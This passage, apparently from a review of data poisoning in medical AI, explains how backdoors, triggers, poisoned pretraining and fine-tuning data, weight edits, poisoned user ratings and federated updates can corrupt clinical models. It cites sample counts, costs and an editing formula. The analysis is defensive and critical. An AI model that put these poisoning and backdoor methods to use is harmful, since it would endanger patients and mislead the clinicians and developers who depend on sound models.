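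False text works similarly, except that the "label" is the next word. Suppose 95 training passages put the maximum daily dose of paracetamol at 4 grams, and five planted articles put it at 8. A model that learned only from these passages would give "8" a probability of about 5%. It would usually answer correctly but occasionally give the dangerous dose.

A trigger avoids this competition with correct data. Add a third input to the sepsis score, t, which is 1 when the notes contain a certain odd phrase and 0 otherwise, and give it a weight v that starts at zero. Each record changes v by

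−r × (p − y) × t.

No clean record contains the phrase, so t is 0 in all of them and they never change the weight v. The attacker adds records of septic patients with the phrase in their notes and "no sepsis" as the answer, and each one lowers v. If the other weights stay where they are, about 20 such records are enough to cancel the patient's score of 1.3 and switch off her alert whenever the phrase appears. That number is the same whether the training set has a thousand clean records or a million.

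A deep network has no separate weight for the trigger, so training on clean data can partly disrupt a backdoor. But clean data don't contain the trigger, so training on them still rarely corrects the model's response to it.

### Why a backdoored model passes an ordinary test

In the sepsis example, t is 0 for every patient in an ordinary test, so v has no effect on any score. A test set ten times larger would not reveal its effect unless it happened to include the phrase.

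*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoor in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. The researchers, mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained the model to switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. On eight general benchmarks, the backdoored model scored within one percentage point of the original.

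The researchers also tried phrases that resembled the trigger. Immediately after poisoning, some of these also made the model switch to German, but further training on clean text largely stopped this. A tester who guessed almost the right phrase would then usually have seen normal behaviour. Clean training can therefore make a backdoor harder to find, even while slowly weakening it.

### Medical misinformation in pretraining

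In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the web. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection that developers use for pretraining. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write false articles in the style of medical research. They bypassed its safeguards with little effort, and 50,000 articles cost less than $100, according to the paper's supplement.

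The researchers then trained models from scratch. They trained those with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens, of which 0.5% or 1% came from the false articles. They trained those with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, of which a much smaller share came from the false articles. The researchers then prompted the models with openings such as a drug's name followed by "risks", and people judged whether the resulting passages could harm a patient.

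The smallest dose of false text that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001% of training tokens. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that this dose raised harmful completions by 4.8% over the unpoisoned model. The false text was vaccine misinformation from 2,000 articles, which replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, according to the passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The increase does not mean that the attacker controlled the model's answers about vaccines, but even a small increase could affect many people if the public used the model.

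The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual benchmarks, including MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. These benchmarks can miss the effects of an attack on a single topic. MedQA's English test has 1,273 questions, so if the attack made a model get ten questions on the poisoned topic wrong, its score would fall by only 0.8 percentage points. The benchmarks are also multiple-choice, whereas Alber and colleagues found the harm in text the models wrote freely.

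Three common remedies did not significantly reduce the harm: telling the model to follow the best medical evidence, giving it relevant abstracts from a store of 23 million, and further training a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these models had learned to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on a commercial assistant. Screening the finished answers against a database of medical relationships caught far more of the harmful content.

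Alber and colleagues put the false articles directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to publish them where a developer's software would collect them and its filters would let them through. Most medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed's papers and abstracts, which are hard to corrupt because journals and a national library control what goes in. Alber and colleagues considered general web pages, question-and-answer sites and video subtitles much easier targets. They classed Wikipedia as stable but noted that a well-timed edit could still end up in a copy of the site. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, another training collection. That is 270 times the smallest proportion found harmful in the medical experiment.

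Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers can also plant text across the web through public discussion pages, such as comment sections. They examine whether this text remains after developers crawl and filter the pages, which earlier experiments, including the medical one, had not done.

### Fine-tuning on false answers

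Hospitals and health software companies can rarely afford to pretrain a large model. They are more likely to fine-tune one, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. An attacker's poisoned examples are then mixed with far fewer clean ones than they would be in pretraining.

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes a test with 1,200 intensive care discharge notes from MIMIC-III, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. The researchers had GPT-4 write a normal and a harmful answer to three questions about each patient. The harmful answers advised against a COVID-19 vaccine, added ibuprofen and warfarin (a combination that raises the risk of serious bleeding), or ordered a long list of unnecessary tests. The researchers then fine-tuned several models on either the normal or the harmful answers. The table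 shows how often three of these models made each recommendation for the test patients.

| Model and training data | COVID-19 vaccine | Dangerous drug pair | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, normal answers | 99.5% | 0.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, harmful answers | 20.4% | 60.2% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4, normal answers | 99.5% | 1.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4, harmful answers | 2.5% | 77.1% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, normal answers | 100% | 5.5% | 46.8% |
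| Llama-3.3 70B, harmful answers | 12.9% | 94.5% | 98.0% |

Newer models have replaced all three. The poisoned models needed no trigger to give bad advice about ordinary patients, and they gave plausible reasons for it. Some of the advice was very dangerous, such as recommending an MRI scan for an unconscious patient with a pacemaker.

The attack required a lot of poisoned data. Harmful recommendations became more common as the researchers replaced more of the normal answers with harmful ones, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the training examples were bad. A clerk who slipped a few false notes into a hospital's archive could not expect results like those in the table. The researchers were considering an attacker who fine-tunes a model maliciously and then distributes it for others to use.

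Benchmark scores again did not reliably reveal poisoning. GPT-4o scored 73.6% on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, after fine-tuning on normal vaccine answers and 69.9% after fine-tuning on harmful ones. That difference is larger than sampling error would easily explain, though the researchers call such differences negligible. But the model that learned to order unnecessary tests scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three benchmarks. The poisoned Llama models' weights also changed more than the clean model's. To detect poisoning from benchmark scores or weight changes, a hospital would need to compare the model with a clean one that had the same training history, which a hospital that bought a poisoned model would not have.

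In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Das, Tariq and colleagues attacked BioGPT, a fairly small model trained on biomedical text. They fine-tuned a copy on 65,000 de-identified breast cancer notes from the Mayo Clinic, then trained it on questions about treatment and side effects whose answers included a drug or phrase the attacker wanted to promote. In one example, the attacker promotes mesna in place of Tylenol (paracetamol) for pain. Mesna protects the bladder during some chemotherapy and is not a painkiller.

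The poisoned models used the promoted terms much more often than clean models did, and their answers were about as fluent and coherent. Das and colleagues call these terms "trigger words", although they appear in the model's answers and don't need to be in the question. Counting them doesn't measure how dangerous an answer is, since a model could mention a drug harmlessly. The researchers poisoned the question-and-answer stage and left the 65,000 notes alone, so the study does not show that falsifying patients' notes could produce this effect.

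### Editing a model's weights

An attacker who has the model's file can plant a false fact by changing the weights directly, and cleaner training data would not prevent this.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, used a method that treats one layer of the network as a kind of lookup table. A list of numbers, k, represents a subject such as insulin. The layer multiplies k by its weight matrix W, and the result, Wk, helps the model recall what insulin does. The attacker first uses gradient descent to find a different result, u, that makes the model say insulin treats low blood sugar when in fact it treats high blood sugar. In simplified form, the edit is then

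W′ = W + (u − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

The new matrix W′ maps k to u. Any input orthogonal to k gives the same output as before, so the model's answers on unrelated subjects hardly change.

Han and colleagues planted 1,025 false biomedical facts in this way, changing about 1.1% of the model's weights. The false completions became much more likely and the true ones less likely, even when the researchers reworded the question. The model also generated text consistent with the falsehoods. After an edit that presented aspirin as a cancer treatment, it wrote more about genes, cells and chemotherapy. Its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts ordinary text, did not change, so a general test would not have revealed the edit.

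A set of 1,048 false statements linked to US medical licensing questions changed 36% of Llama-3 8B's answers. Accuracy may have fallen by less than 36 points, since some of the original answers may also have been wrong. Das and colleagues also tried weight editing on BioGPT, which produced less coherent text than poisoned fine-tuning did. This suggests that stealth depends on the model and on how carefully the attacker makes the edit.

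Editing a model was a more reliable way to plant false facts than fine-tuning it on false statements, and it did less damage to unrelated answers. Han and colleagues, who compared the two methods, describe the fine-tuning as a data poisoning attack, but they trained the model only on the false statements. In a real poisoning attack, clean training data would dilute those statements, so the advantage of editing may be even larger in practice. But an attacker who edits a model must also replace the file that the hospital or its vendor will run.

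### Poisoned models from a supplier

Sharing models gives attackers a chance to tamper with them. Han and colleagues describe how research groups commonly download an open model from a public repository, fine-tune it on their own data and upload the result for others. Anyone along that chain could edit the weights or add poisoned training examples before passing the model on. Das and colleagues recount that the makers of PoisonGPT publicly demonstrated this by editing an open model to spread false information and uploading it to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models.

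In one of Abtahi and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, an intruder or dishonest employee adds 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples while a commercial vendor trains a foundation model for medical images or clinical text. Between 50 and 200 institutions then adapt the model for local use, and each hospital sees only its own few errors. Building a model in-house would not necessarily avoid this, because hospitals usually start from someone else's pretrained model and often have smaller security teams than a large vendor.

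The scenario works only if the backdoor survives each hospital's fine-tuning. Abtahi and colleagues assume it does, citing research on backdoors designed to persist, but the evidence from language models is mixed. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then trained the models further in the usual way. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, backdoors that produced gibberish survived, but those that made a model obey harmful requests mostly did not. Souly and colleagues also cite work that found backdoors persist more often in larger models.

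Souly and colleagues also tried to remove their own German-language backdoor. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples made it much less effective in GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia. The examples were German questions with English answers, so they targeted exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted. A hospital that did not know its X-ray model had a backdoor could not write equivalent examples. Ordinary clean fine-tuning also almost eliminated a backdoor in a Llama model, but this took about 100,000 examples, and a hospital may have only about a thousand for a specialised task.

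### Number of samples or share of the data

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker had to poison a fixed share, such as 0.1%, a larger dataset would require more poisoned data, and the largest models would be the safest. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption in what they describe as the largest experiments of their kind.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded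 if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have hidden some dilution by the extra clean text. The fine-tuning experiments help to rule this out because they kept the model the same. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and increased the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The success rate hardly changed for a given number of poisoned examples. They fitted the results with

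success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b),

where n is the size of the training set and b is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The share falls from 3% to 0.034%, while the number barely rises. The researchers caution that other formulas might fit the same data.

The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on the developer's training settings, however. In tests on GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. That change made more difference than a hundredfold increase in clean data. An outside attacker would not know these settings and would have to plant extra samples to be confident of success.

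The study has other limits that matter for medicine. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Its main attack produced gibberish, which a doctor would notice. Nobody has shown that a subtler backdoor, such as one that lowers a drug dose only for certain notes, can be planted with equally few documents. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not follow an attack from poisoned pretraining through to a finished assistant.

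Abtahi and colleagues extend the claim to health care in general, writing that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise medical AI systems whatever the size of the dataset, typically with success rates of 60% or more. They apply this to image classifiers and scheduling software as well as language models. Much of the support comes from outside medicine. For language models used in "clinical documentation and diagnosis", their summary table cites a study that used standard language datasets. The evidence for radiology and pathology classifiers comes mostly from collections of everyday photographs, with some medical images. For vision transformers, a newer type of image model, the table cites a 2018 paper, published about two years before the paper that introduced them. These sources make backdoors in medical image models plausible, but they do not establish how many poisoned samples it would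 take to compromise a hospital's own model. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that the success rates were measured in laboratory conditions and that they did not attack any hospital system.

They say the number of poisoned samples matters because training repeats them. Training often passes through the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples would expose the model to the false pattern 750 to 1,250 times, which they consider enough regardless of the amount of clean data. But each pass also repeats the clean samples, so the ratio of poisoned to clean samples stays the same. Repetition might help an attacker who has slightly too few samples, but it cannot explain why extra clean data fail to dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their models with a single pass and still found that the number of poisoned samples mattered most.

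A better explanation is the one in the sepsis example, where clean records never changed the trigger's weight. It also suggests that the claim stops holding when an attacker wants to change a model's answers about ordinary patients. The attacker then has to outweigh the correct examples of similar patients, and a larger dataset usually contains more of them. This is probably why the attack in the study of discharge notes needed such a large share of harmful answers. That study alone can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned notes matters, because its training set always had 1,000 notes, so the two rose together.

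The share of poisoned records matters among those that bear on the same question, rather than across the whole dataset. Another of Abtahi and colleagues' scenarios involves altering 500 to 1,000 of more than 100,000 historical transplant records, at most 1% of the archive, to favour a particular centre. But if the centre had performed 2,000 of the transplants, 500 altered records would be a quarter of the model's training data on that centre. In their opening scenario, 250 poisoned images among a million make a model miss early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. Unlike a rare trigger, these groups should already appear in the archive's correctly labelled scans, and the attack would have to overcome the effect of those scans.

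Medical misinformation falls between these cases. False vaccine articles contain no secret phrase, but they mainly have to outweigh other text about vaccines, not the rest of the web. Alber and colleagues' 2,000 articles raised the rate of harmful answers in a dataset of 100 billion tokens. In a dataset ten times larger, with ten times as much accurate text about vaccines, the same articles would probably have less effect, but the experiment did not test this. Adding more data may therefore give some protection against false claims about common subjects and very little against rare triggers. Uncommon drugs are vulnerable even without a trigger because an attacker would have fewer accurate passages to outweigh. Specific medication names were among the rarest medical terms that Alber and colleagues counted in The Pile.

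## Poisoning through feedback and retraining after deployment

If the hospital or vendor recalibrates, fine-tunes or retrains a model on records from daily use, a false record among them can alter the model's answers for later patients. Daily use cannot poison a frozen model, because the records it processes do not change its weights.

Recalibration gives an attacker the least room. One common method keeps the model's score z and adjusts only two numbers, a and b:

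p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × z))).

An attacker who adds enough patients falsely recorded as healthy lowers a, so the model raises fewer alerts for everyone. But two patients with the same z still get the same p, so the attacker cannot make the model fail one without failing the other. Retraining removes this limit because it can change every weight.

### How often clinical models change

Most clinical models seem to go unchanged for long periods. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models that clinicians used to predict patients' outcomes. Only seven (13%) had changed after going into use. Four were recalibrated, two had inputs removed, and the review lists no method for the seventh. Papers published soon after a launch cannot report later updates, so the true share may be higher.

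Regulated devices change even less freely. In the US, a predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make agreed changes without a new application. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. Other devices can generally change only after another review. China's regulator does not allow a device to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*.

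Even when a device is locked, poisoned data can affect its next version if the maker retrains it. The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, retrained it under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity. A model trained on poisoned data would have had to meet them too, but one with a backdoor might have done so.

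*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* notes that hospitals usually update a model in response to a problem and seldom on a schedule. An attacker may therefore wait years for a chance to poison a model, or could try to cause a problem that prompts an update.

### Alerts, reports and tests as labels

When a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert, the developer may store the dismissal as a label of "no sepsis". Anyone who receives alerts, or has a colleague's login, can add labels this way. A model retrained on these labels learns to predict which alerts staff dismiss, and these include alerts about sick patients whom staff are already treating.

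Colacci, Adam and colleagues at St Michael's Hospital in Toronto asked clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, a model that predicts which ward patients will deteriorate. The clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, 2025). A developer who used disagreement as a label would have marked about a third of these patients as safe based on a first impression. Dismissals are more useful to an attacker who wants to suppress alerts than to one who wants to create false ones, because a patient the model never flags produces no alert to accept or dismiss.

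If a vendor trains a model on the reports that radiologists sign, anyone who can edit a draft before signature can add or delete a finding, and the next version of the model learns to write reports like the edited one. A radiologist who signs a wrong draft unchanged also affects training by labelling the mistake as correct, much as the London clinic did when it saved an invented diabetes diagnosis.

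Some labels are wrong because nobody did the test. Developers often count untested patients as healthy, and many sepsis models define the disease by laboratory results, so a patient without results cannot have sepsis in the training data. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, describe the recorded answer this way:

recorded answer = the true answer if staff tested the patient, and "healthy" if they did not.

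Suppose 20% of a certain kind of patient have a disease, and staff test half of them, chosen without regard to who is ill. If untested patients are recorded as healthy, the records will show the disease in 10%, and the model will learn that figure. Anyone who orders tests or sets the rules for ordering them can therefore alter the training labels. A manager who restricts a test on one ward, whether to save money or as sabotage, adds false healthy labels to the records without entering any false values. An auditor who compared the labels with the laboratory results would find that they matched.

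A model can rank patients equally accurately in two groups even if one group was tested less. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens proved that this happens when the groups have the same mix of characteristics and the same link between those characteristics and disease, because the model then cannot treat the groups differently. They consider these conditions unlikely in practice.

### A loop that repeats its own mistakes

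A model can also influence who gets tested. Suppose a model misses 10% of patients with a disease, and the hospital tests only the patients it flags. The hospital records the missed patients as healthy, so the next model learns to classify similar patients as healthy and also misses 10% of the remaining patients with the disease. If every later version does the same, the miss rate after k rounds of retraining is 1 − 0.9^(k+1).

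| Model | Missed per 1,000 patients with the disease | True miss rate | Miss rate on recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| After one round | 190 | 19% | 10% |
| After two rounds | 271 | 27% | 10% |
| After three rounds | 344 | 34% | 10% |

The last column stays the same because the hospital can count only the cases it knows about. When it tests the first retrained model on its own records, it finds only 900 of the 1,000 patients with the disease, and the model misses 90 of those 900.

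All these assumptions are invented, and they are pessimistic. Some missed patients come back with worse symptoms and get the right diagnosis. If this corrects half the false labels in each round, the miss rate rises to 14.5%, then 16.5%, and levels off at about 18%.

An imperfect model can start this loop by accident, but an attacker can also start it deliberately by hiding cases until the next retraining, for example by altering scans that show one kind of tumour or by changing the diagnoses. The new model then misses that kind of tumour without further tampering, and its misses become false labels in the training data for its successor. If an attack adds five percentage points to the original miss rate, about four of them remain after two rounds of retraining without corrections, but only one remains if the hospital corrects half of the false labels.

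Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated such feedback loops with real intensive care records in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, although they used false alarms instead of missed cases. They reasoned that a model might wrongly predict that a patient will die, doctors might then switch to palliative care, and the patient's death would confirm the prediction. When clinicians in the simulation always followed the model, its false positive rate grew with every update.

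*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), a second study by the same team, used about 31,000 records and updated several models year by year. When a fifth of surviving patients got a false alarm at the start, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, the simplest model tested. The larger network could fit the false labels more closely. The team warns that such a model can look stable or even improve when its operators score it on the recorded outcomes. A silent trial, in which clinicians do not see the model's output, cannot reveal the problem because nobody acts on the errors.

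The main simulations assumed that every false alarm became a recorded death, which is far worse than what happens on any real ward. The decline was smaller when only some of the errors reached the records. Adam and colleagues say their results hold equally for missed cases.

Correct predictions can also distort retraining. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient recovers, the record shows a patient who never deteriorated, and the next model may learn that similar patients are safe. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this "updating away useful signals". For CHARTwatch, Colacci and colleagues combined simulations with observations from the wards and estimated that each retraining would lower the model's AUC by less than 2%, but that the losses would add up. A hospital could attribute a slow decline to this effect and miss data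 poisoning that was happening at the same time.

### Ratings of language model answers

Many language model applications show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and their developers periodically train the models on these ratings. Anyone with an account can submit ratings, including a patient or a drug company's employee. The buttons let users judge the model's answers but not write their own answers for the training data.

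One widely used method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, takes pairs of answers to the same question and minimises

−log σ(β × (r_preferred − r_rejected)).

For each answer, r is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. σ is the same function that turned z into a probability in the sepsis score, and β is a constant that scales the difference. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, whether or not the preferred answer is true.

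Users can rate a model's answers but can't write them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) got around this by telling a model to flip a coin and reply with one of two sentences, one true and one false. They rated the false reply up and the true one down. They then trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 ratings that included 200 of these. The training method, KTO, needs only ratings of single replies, not pairs. The table shows how often the trained model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

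| What the ratings promoted | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. A large number of clean ratings gave little protection. With 100 poisoned ratings among about 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

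The results for open questions were mostly weak, and they are more relevant to medicine because doctors and patients rarely offer a chatbot two answers to choose from. Even with 5,000 of 10,000 ratings poisoned, the model produced the false claim in only 16% of open answers. Under DPO the effect was about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. This is much smaller than the effect under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

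The insecure code is the exception because the model could already write the program both safely and unsafely, and the ratings only had to make the unsafe version more likely. Choosing between two real drugs for the same condition seems closer to this than to learning about an invented animal, so a company might find it easier to promote its own product than to plant a false disease. This is a guess, since the experiment included no medical questions. Hillel and colleagues also did the training themselves, so their poisoned ratings did not have to pass a company's filters.

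An attacker who can write the answers as well as rate them has more control. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) describes such attacks on a reward model, a second model that learns from ratings to score answers. The poisoned reward models were hard to recognise from their evaluation scores. Making a language model praise a target was also generally easier than making it criticise one, which again favours promotion over smears.

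Abtahi and colleagues apply this to a hospital in a hypothetical scenario. An insider adds 100 to 200 biased ratings to the 1,000 to 5,000 examples that the hospital uses to adapt a language model, and the model learns to recommend particular drugs when a case contains certain cues. They have medium confidence in the scenario, which in their scheme means that similar studies in related fields support it. The poisoned share would be 2% to 20%, which includes the 10% used in Hillel and colleagues' main tests. But those tests suggest that the model's free-text recommendations could be much harder to change than its choices from a list.

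Another of their hypothetical scenarios, also rated medium, involves an agent that plans operating theatre lists and uses reinforcement learning to maximise a score, or reward, for its schedules. Someone with access to the system enters false feedback, and the agent starts to favour certain surgeons. For example, if the reward depended only on whether operations finished on time, a surgeon's staff could record late finishes as punctual, and the agent would learn to give that surgeon the best slots. Other patients would wait longer, but the schedule would still look efficient because punctuality was the only measure. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a hospital would take three to six months to notice.

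### Updates from other hospitals

In federated learning, the false data can be at a hospital that the others have no right to inspect. In each round, a coordinator sends the current weights to every hospital. Each one trains on its own patients and returns its new weights, and the coordinator averages them. For K hospitals of equal size,

w_new = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K) / K.

Anyone at a member hospital who can change the local training data or the software that sends the update can alter the shared model.

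Averaging is weak protection against a backdoor, even when the attacker controls only one hospital among 50 and so has 2% of the influence. In the sepsis example, the trigger is a rare phrase whose weight v starts at zero and has to reach −1.3 to cancel a patient's score. The phrase never appears at the 49 honest hospitals, so they return v unchanged. If the malicious hospital returns −1.3 every time, v covers 2% of the remaining distance in each round, getting about halfway in 35 rounds and 95% of the way in 150. The attacker could instead return −65 and finish in one round, although a coordinator that screens out extreme updates should catch that.

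Updates from honest hospitals help counteract poisoned ones when the attack concerns ordinary patients, but they help least with rare diseases, which some hospitals may not see at all. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical federated scenario in which one compromised hospital among 20 to 50 sends poisoned updates to a shared pathology model, which then misclassifies rare cancers at every hospital. They rate their confidence as medium and expect detection to take more than a year.

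The paper's experimental support for this is weak. Its summary table reports that a single malicious participant with 250 poisoned samples achieved a success rate of at least 60% in a simulated federation with 10,000 samples per participant. The table does not give the number of honest participants, so the share of attackers is unknown. It also cites a study of language models as the source of the result, which is poor evidence about a cancer classifier.

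By one estimate, 250 poisoned samples from one of 50 hospitals, each with 20,000 samples, would make up 0.025% of the combined data and escape any statistical check. But in federated learning nobody holds the combined data, so only the hospital that contributed the poisoned samples could look for them. They would make up 1.25% of the data there, and the attacker may work at that hospital.

### AI-written notes and staged visits

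Notes written by AI scribes are another source of training data, though nobody intended them as feedback. Once a clinician has signed a note, the hospital may train other models on it, or the vendor may use it to train the scribe itself. The vendor, the clinician and the patient all influence the text. A model trained on such notes learns the scribe's omissions and fabrications along with the facts.

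Repeated training on a model's own output can also erase rare cases. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, a review of artificial data in medicine, describes research on this effect, known as model collapse. Models reliably deteriorated when each generation's output replaced the real data, but could remain stable when developers kept the real data and added to it. Although the research was not about clinical notes, it suggests that a hospital should keep its older, human-written notes when it retrains. An attacker's poisoned text would then have more genuine text to outweigh.

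Patients can also put false information into clinical notes. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which recruits attend real appointments with scripted histories. The recruits describe unusual heart symptoms, play them down as probably just stress, and use a set phrase, such as saying that the trouble began after a change of diet. When the health system retrains its models on the resulting notes, the models learn to treat such symptoms as less serious. The attacker would need 200 to 500 recruits over 12 to 18 months, at $100 to $400 each, for a total of $20,000 to $200,000.

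Abtahi and colleagues list this attack as having no precedent and rate their confidence as low. Its strength is that every entry would be authentic, with real patients, real visits and accurate bills. Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy and anti-discrimination law would make hospitals reluctant to search for suspicious patterns across patients, though they describe the obstacles as practical hurdles, not absolute legal barriers.

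The plan has a weakness that they do not discuss. The recruits presumably have healthy hearts, so their records would correctly link the set phrase with an absence of heart disease. The attack would then harm only patients who have heart disease and say the phrase. If the phrase is rare, few such patients will ever say it. If it is common, the archive already contains records of ill patients who said it, which would counteract the false pattern. The attacker would also need several hundred people to keep a secret for more than a year. An insider who can change a few hundred diagnoses directly could do the same damage more easily and with less risk of discovery.

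## How poisoned data creates bias against groups of patients

An insider who can change a few hundred diagnoses in a training archive can target one group of patients. If the changed diagnoses all belong to children, or to women, the next model trained on the archive may miss disease more often in that group and still work well for everyone else. This higher miss rate in one group than in others is called underdiagnosis bias. Many clinical models have it without being attacked, so a deliberate attack is hard to recognise.

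### Two error rates within a group

The false negative rate is the share of patients with a disease whom the model calls healthy. The false omission rate is the share of patients called healthy who in fact have the disease. For one group,

false negative rate = missed patients / all patients in the group who have the disease;

false omission rate = missed patients / all patients in the group whom the model calls healthy.

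The first rate is the risk that the model misses a sick patient. The second is the risk that a "healthy" result is wrong.

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have pneumonia. An attacker targets a group that includes 1,000 of the patients and 100 of the pneumonia cases. At first, the model detects 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of patients without pneumonia in every group. The attacker then poisons the training data, and the retrained model misses 60% of the target group's pneumonia cases instead of 10%, while its other results stay the same.

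| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases in the target group | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Group's false negative rate | 10% | 60% |
| Group's false omission rate | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| Group's accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Overall false negative rate | 10% | 15% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 89.5% |

Overall accuracy barely moves because the harm gets diluted twice:

drop in overall accuracy = group's share of patients × share of the group with the disease × rise in its false negative rate.

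Here that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or half a percentage point. Chance alone could produce a difference that large between two samples of 10,000 patients. The overall false negative rate is a better warning because it leaves out the 9,000 healthy patients, but it does not show that all 50 extra misses are in one group.

### Flipped labels in chest X-rays

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, carried out this attack on a public collection of 26,684 chest X-rays from a pneumonia detection competition run by the RSNA, a radiology society. They changed labels from pneumonia to no finding without altering the images. They targeted 17 groups, one at a time: two sexes, five age bands, and the ten combinations of sex and age. For each group they flipped 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the pneumonia labels, choosing the images at random. They flipped labels in the training images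 and in the validation images, which developers use to monitor training, but not in the test images. They then trained DenseNet121, a standard image network, on the resulting data.

To compare groups, the researchers defined a vulnerability score, ν. For each flipping rate r they took y, the group's false negative rate minus the rate for all patients, and fitted the curve

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−α − νr)).

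A positive ν means the group does worse relative to everyone else as the attacker flips more labels, and a negative ν means it does relatively better. The table shows ν for each target group on the competition's test images and on two outside collections, CheXpert (191,023 images) and MIMIC (230,711 images).

| Target group | Share of training images | ν, own test | ν, CheXpert | ν, MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
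| Male | 56% | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Female | 44% | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Age 0–20 | 6% | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| Age 20–40 | 25% | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Age 40–60 | 44% | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Age 60–80 | 24% | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |

The youngest patients were the most vulnerable age group and those aged 40 to 60 the least. Both results held with two other networks, ResNet50 and InceptionV3. The result for sex did not hold, since males were more vulnerable than females with both networks.

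The attack also affected patients similar to those it targeted. Flipping labels for patients aged 60 to 80 raised ν to 1.74 for those aged 40 to 60, and flipping them for patients aged 20 to 40 raised it to 1.93 for the youngest group.

The bias mostly carried over to the outside collections, so a hospital that bought such a model could also get its bias. Bias against patients aged 60 to 80 could affect a larger share of people there, because this group made up 23% of the competition's test images but about 40% of the images in CheXpert and MIMIC. The youngest group was the exception, but neither outside collection includes children, and fewer than 1% of their images come from anyone in the 0–20 band, so these results can't be used to judge whether bias against children would transfer.

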